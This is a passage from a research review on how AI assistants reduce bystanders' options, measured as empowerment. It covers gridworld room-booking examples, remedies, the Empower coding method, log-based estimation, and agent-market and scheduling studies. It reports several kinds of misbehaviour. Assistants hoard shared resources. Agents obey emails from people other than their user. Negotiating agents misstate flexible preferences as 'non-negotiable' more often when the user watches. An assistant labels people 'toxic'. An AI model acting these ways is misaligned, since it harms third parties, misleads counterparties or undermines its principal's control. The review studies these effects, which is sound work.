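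The cap achieves this without any information about the colleague, but it can't adapt. If the colleague is on holiday, the manager still loses 0.42 bits of empowerment and nobody gains. An assistant that counted the colleague's empowerment and knew about the holiday would hold all three rooms until the colleague came back. The cap also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as filling both permitted rooms at the only hour when the colleague is free.

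### What each remedy has to know

The remedies that adapt to bystanders need information that a personal assistant may not have.

| Remedy | What it needs to know about bystanders | What happens with many bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Joint empowerment | What actions each one can take and where those lead | The user's share of the score shrinks |
| Fair objective | Each one's possible goals and how they would pursue them | The people with the least power dominate the score |
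| Considerate reinforcement learning | How likely different rewards or prospects are | One combined estimate can cover everyone, but its weight needs resetting |
| Restricted powers | Nothing about individuals, only which powers tend to do harm | One rule covers everyone |

Joint empowerment requires the least knowledge of what people want, but Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant could know every bystander's possible actions. The user's position also gets worse as the group grows. If the manager has three colleagues, the total is highest when three of the four people get one room each, whether or not the manager is one of them. The fair objective has the same tie, because its axioms require it to treat everyone alike.

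The fair objective also depends on who is counted. At $\xi = 1$, two people with 3 bits each give a score of 2, while one person with 3 bits gives a score of 3. If the designer counted only the people in the room, an assistant could improve its score by getting a bystander to leave. Counting absent people as well avoids this, but then somebody has to decide which absent people to count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large applications would raise this kind of problem.

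Considerate reinforcement learning can work without identifying anyone, as long as the designer has a reasonable estimate of what future occupants will want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to get such an estimate in a realistic setting. They also note that agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If one person's goals are worth 100 points each and another's are worth 1, equal coefficients don't treat them equally. Measuring in bits or probabilities avoids this problem, but a bit of control over meeting rooms may matter less to someone than a bit of control over their own front door.

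### Loyalty or equal regard

No formula settles how much the bystander should count. The argument for loyalty is that the manager relies on the assistant to pursue the manager's interests, and an assistant that gave equal weight to fifty colleagues would be closer to a service for the whole office. People would have little reason to use it for their own affairs, and the bystanders would then gain nothing from its concern for them. Yang and colleagues treat help for the user as the core purpose in this setting, and the first version of their paper questions whether joint empowerment is an effective objective if the user loses too much. Loyalty also makes sense because the assistant usually has far better information about its user than about anyone else.

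Bystanders can lose out even though some may have loyal assistants of their own. If every assistant in the office reserves rooms early to keep its user's options open, the fastest assistants get the rooms, and people without an assistant get none.

The argument for equal regard is that the bystander never agreed to the arrangement. The manager chose the assistant, benefits from it and can switch it off, while the colleague finds the rooms taken. Someone else's ownership of the software doesn't make the colleague's loss smaller. In the revised version, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user to preserve a bystander's agency may be better aligned with society's values. Heitzig and Potham go further, starting from a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. They find support for this duty in consequentialist, duty-based and virtue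 ethics.

How much the two positions differ depends on who the user is. A care recipient who can't leave bed without help is probably the least powerful person in the house, so an objective that favours the weakest would mostly serve the user. A manager's assistant is a harder case, because the junior colleagues it displaces may already have fewer options than the manager. Sometimes the user also has a selfish reason to want bystanders protected. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who uses and studies assistive robots, who says patients won't regularly use a device unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

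Heitzig and Potham also describe a compromise in which the assistant serves its user within a limit. In its simplest form, an action is permissible only if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t})}\Big] \;\le\; \frac{2^{-\eta P(s_{\text{now}})}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $s_0$ is the state that follows the action and $\eta$ is a positive number that discourages trading power at one time for power at another. The right-hand side is what the sum would be if the group's power stayed at its present level forever. The assistant may therefore do whatever is best for the user, as long as it doesn't expect the group's power to decline in the long run. This gives the user priority without giving them everything. It protects the group's score, however, so one bystander can still lose if a weaker person gains enough. There may also be situations in which every available action breaks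 the rule, for instance when people are about to lose power for reasons the assistant can't affect.

Somebody still has to choose the limit or the weights. Users give something up when an assistant protects bystanders and get little in return, so many would set the weight to zero if they could. Bystanders have the opposite incentive. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could even set a caring coefficient to diminish other people's wellbeing, and a user with a grudge might do so. In an office, the employer is better placed to set a minimum level of protection that no user can switch off, such as a cap on held rooms, and to let users be more generous. In a private home, the user may own both the space and the assistant, and then nobody else can set a minimum to protect the caregiver.

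## Evidence beyond gridworlds

All the measurements of bystander disempowerment so far come from small grids in which simple programs stand in for people. Yang and colleagues mention a nurse's robot that obstructs a patient and a coding assistant whose changes break other developers' work, but only as illustrations. As of October 2026, a limited search found no study that measures a bystander's empowerment around a robot or a deployed language-model agent, though related experiments cover parts of the question.

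### What changes outside the grid

In a grid, a box either blocks a cell or doesn't, and the assistant can see where everyone is. In a hospital corridor, a person may be able to squeeze past a robot, so obstruction comes in degrees and can't be measured by counting cells. The robot also may not see everyone. Limited vision should reduce targeted harm more than careless harm, because the robot has to notice a bystander to get in their way at the right moment, but it can park in a doorway without knowing that anyone wants to pass.

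Deployed assistants also have different objectives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as still central to training language-model assistants. An assistant that people rate on how well it did what they asked is more like the gridworld assistant that knew its user's goal than the one trained on empowerment. The assistant that knew the goal had the higher rates of disempowerment. But a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about sharing and courtesy, whereas a gridworld assistant starts with no such knowledge. Nobody has measured how much this restrains a language model when its user would gain from ignoring other people.

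Real bystanders can object, and language-model agents often do what other people tell them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has picked, and a contact emails to suggest another. Such messages, from people with no authority over the task, made the agents fail 42.2% of tasks. With these messages, the strongest models failed 55% of the tasks they had previously passed.

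A colleague who wants a room back could therefore try emailing the manager's assistant. Lia and Dipta count obeying anyone other than the user as a failure because only the user may change the task, and the harm in their tests falls on the user. They did not test whether agents can distinguish someone overriding the user from someone asking the agent to stop harming them.

Objecting also requires knowing whom to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't identify the account behind it.

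### Training a language model to empower its user

The most direct link between the gridworld objective and language models is a method called Empower. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. The assistant is meant to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

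Training starts from finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and asks an ordinary language model how predictable the next stretch is. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation that is predictable enough:

$$i^* = \max\{i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program so far, in tokens (words or parts of words), $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the language model gives to the next $i$ tokens, and $\eta$ is a limit the designer sets. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.32, so the continuation needs a probability of at least 80%, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first three together have a probability of 81%, but all four have 41%, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

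The connection with empowerment is an upper bound:

$$I(\ell_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\approx\; -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

The programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the future text, $\ell^+$, than there is uncertainty about the token. Typing predictable text therefore gives the programmer almost no control, so the assistant may as well type it. But uncertainty is a crude guide to which choices matter. A choice between ten equally likely variable names counts for 3.32 bits, while a choice between two algorithms counts for only 1 bit. The same weakness made a panel of light switches look better than a working door.

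Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with a language model playing the programmer. Assistants trained with Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on continuations that ignored predictability. The model that played the programmer had also written the training programs, which might have helped every trained assistant, but Empower had the highest success rate even when a different model played the programmer. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* omits the 192% figure but keeps the results with people.

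Those results come from 18 people, who each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Fourteen (78%) said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant. The published p-value of 0.015 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.03. Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, a split that could easily be due to chance.

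| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the other assistant. That assistant was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, so the study can't show whether people liked Empower because it stopped at the right moments or because it interrupted less. Comparing Empower with an assistant trained to make equally short suggestions would separate these explanations.

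Every measure concerns the user, since nobody else works on a competitive programming problem. The method also gives an assistant little reason to hoard, because it imitates text that people have already written. The gridworld assistants found their harmful strategies by searching for actions that increase the user's control, which this method never does. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that take predictable actions automatically. If a manager already held rooms all week, a calendar agent of this kind would do the same, and more reliably.

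### Estimating empowerment from logs

Finding out what such an agent does to a colleague would require measuring empowerment without a grid. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to do this from text logs. Their method, EELMA, needs only what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw some steps later. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation end up close together, and learns two scores:

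$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(o_t, a_t, o_*) - g(o_t, o_*)\big]$$

The score $g$ reflects how well the present observation $o_t$ predicts the later observation $o_*$, and $f$ reflects how well $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ together predict it. The average difference between the two scores is the information that the action adds about $o_*$.

In text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the right answer is known, EELMA's estimates ranked situations nearly correctly (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When the researchers randomly reworded the gridworld's descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for simple counting. The method also worked on simulated websites. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration page. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and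 typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True information can't be negative, so these estimates are more useful for comparisons than as exact amounts.

The estimates were less useful when agents had influence over things that didn't matter. In a customer-service test, small models made up many kinds of invalid commands. Each produced a different error message, so the models appeared to have a lot of control even though they completed hardly any tasks.

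Song and colleagues measured only the agent's own empowerment, but the formula also works for a person's actions. An evaluator could enter a colleague's observations and actions instead, estimate the colleague's empowerment under each of two assistants, and take the difference. The invalid commands show how this estimate could be too high. Suppose the colleague clicks on each of three rooms equally often and always gets a refusal that names the room. Because the three refusals differ, the colleague appears to have $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits of empowerment, the same as if every booking had succeeded. Recording the state of the calendar instead of the colleague's screen would fix this.

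Other problems would remain. A colleague who has given up on booking rooms leaves no attempts in the log, so the method has no data on whether an attempt would have worked. A colleague who books a room after hearing that its meeting is off will seem to have caused an outcome that was partly luck. The method also needs a lot of data. Song and colleagues used 800 recorded runs across the two games in their main accuracy test, whereas someone who books a room five times a week makes about 250 bookings a year.

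### Markets where one side has the stronger agent

Disempower-Grid has only one assistant, but if everyone in an office has their own, each person is a bystander to everyone else's. The best evidence on this situation comes from *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), a market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each person told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave every agent $100 to spend. The agents haggled with each other without human intervention. The researchers ran the market four times with the same people and belongings. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

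In the mixed runs, people with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku, a big difference given the average of 5.7 deals per person across all runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The price estimates hold the other side's model fixed, so they come close to measuring what a bystander loses when somebody else gets a better agent. The average price was about $20, so the loss is 12 or 13% per deal. Anthropic warns that this estimate may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. The estimate also comes from haggling, where each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. It therefore fits the view that people's options compete, but it provides little evidence about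 harm where nobody's interests conflict.

The number of deals is closer to a measure of options. Opus agents might have made deals that would otherwise never have happened, or taken deals from people represented by Haiku. The published totals are weak evidence for the second explanation, though four runs are too few to settle the question. The first all-Opus run had 186 deals and the other three runs averaged 199, so unless the second all-Opus run had more than 224, the mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the first run. If weaker agents had simply failed to make deals, the mixed markets should have had fewer.

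People on the losing side did not seem to notice their loss, which suggests that being able to object would do little to protect them. They rated the deals' fairness at 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus, on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

The losses were smaller in a simulated market. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and older or smaller models as the weak ones. Buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers in deals between two strong agents. However, this figure covers only the 39 cases in which every pairing of models reached a deal. It excludes failed negotiations, where a user with a weak agent would lose an option.

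Some of what negotiating agents do to the other side also seems pointless. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 2.9% of negotiations when the user was absent and 17.4% when the user was present. One user called a figure a target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side the figure was "non-negotiable". Presenting preferences as demands hardly improved the results. The gridworld assistant similarly closed a corridor it could have left open, although the negotiation study did not measure what the other side lost.

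Both sides had an agent in Anthropic's market and in the simulated one, so neither market shows what happens to a person who has to negotiate without an agent.

### Shared calendars

The available tests of meeting scheduling treat it as cooperation, so they have no clear bystanders. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent finds a meeting time for several people in 216 scenarios, half of which hide some of the people's constraints. The agent serves everyone, but a meeting counts as a success if it suits all the mandatory participants, even if it leaves out the optional ones. The optional participants are therefore the closest to bystanders in this test, and a separate attendance score would show when they are left out.

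*CalBench* (2026) gives each agent a private calendar and compares the disruption the agents cause with the least possible. It is a promising basis for a bystander experiment because displacing somebody's earlier plans already counts against the agents. The experiment would need to add a person whose plans no agent is trying to protect. The same limited search found no comparable experiment in a shared codebase or building.

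### Users and groups who lose control

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, users sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant had written them. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers say their concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities", so a person can be disempowered in their sense without losing any options. The reverse is also possible, since a colleague with no rooms left to book could still have accurate beliefs and act on their own values.

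In some conversations, the assistant declared a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. That person may lose a lot, but a transcript of the user's chat can't show it. Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more positively than usual. If users favor responses that may harm them, their ratings are unlikely to protect third parties.

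Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model group decisions in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle a question if they agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, there are ten smallest decisive coalitions, one for each set of three members. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. In the model's end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. The model would capture a change in who sets the office's booking rules, but not a colleague who loses every room while the rules stay the same.

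### An experiment that would measure the bystander

A simulated office could provide the missing measurement. A language-model assistant would work for a manager, and colleagues would book the same three rooms for themselves. The experiment would then go as follows:

1. At a random moment, copy the whole office, including the calendar and the assistant's memory.
2. In each copy, have one colleague request a different room.
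3. Let everyone carry on, including the real assistant, and record which room the colleague has when the meeting is due.
4. Repeat this many times, and calculate how much information the request carries about the result.
5. Do the same with no assistant, with a weaker model, and with a simple rule that books rooms as a considerate secretary would.

Keeping the real assistant running in the copies avoids the main flaw in the gridworld program, which replaced the assistant with a random one. The calculation is also simple. If a request for any of the three rooms succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the colleague with no room, the colleague has $p\log_2 3$ bits of empowerment. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% would reduce this from 1.43 bits to 0.95.

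The researchers should also record how many of the meetings they wanted the colleagues were able to hold, since options and reward don't always change together. Running the experiment with and without a way for colleagues to email the assistant would show whether objecting helps. To test the effect of the assistant's objective, the researchers could tell it either to keep the manager's week flexible or to arrange particular meetings. They could also add rooms to test the effect of competition, and limit how many rooms the assistant can hold to test the effect of its control over the environment.

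The researchers can't copy an office of real people. They could instead ask colleagues to make randomly chosen requests and then cancel them, which would also cover rooms that people had stopped trying to book. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, they would need about 200 requests with each assistant. Requests in the same office depend on the same calendar, so each set of 200 would have to come from many offices.
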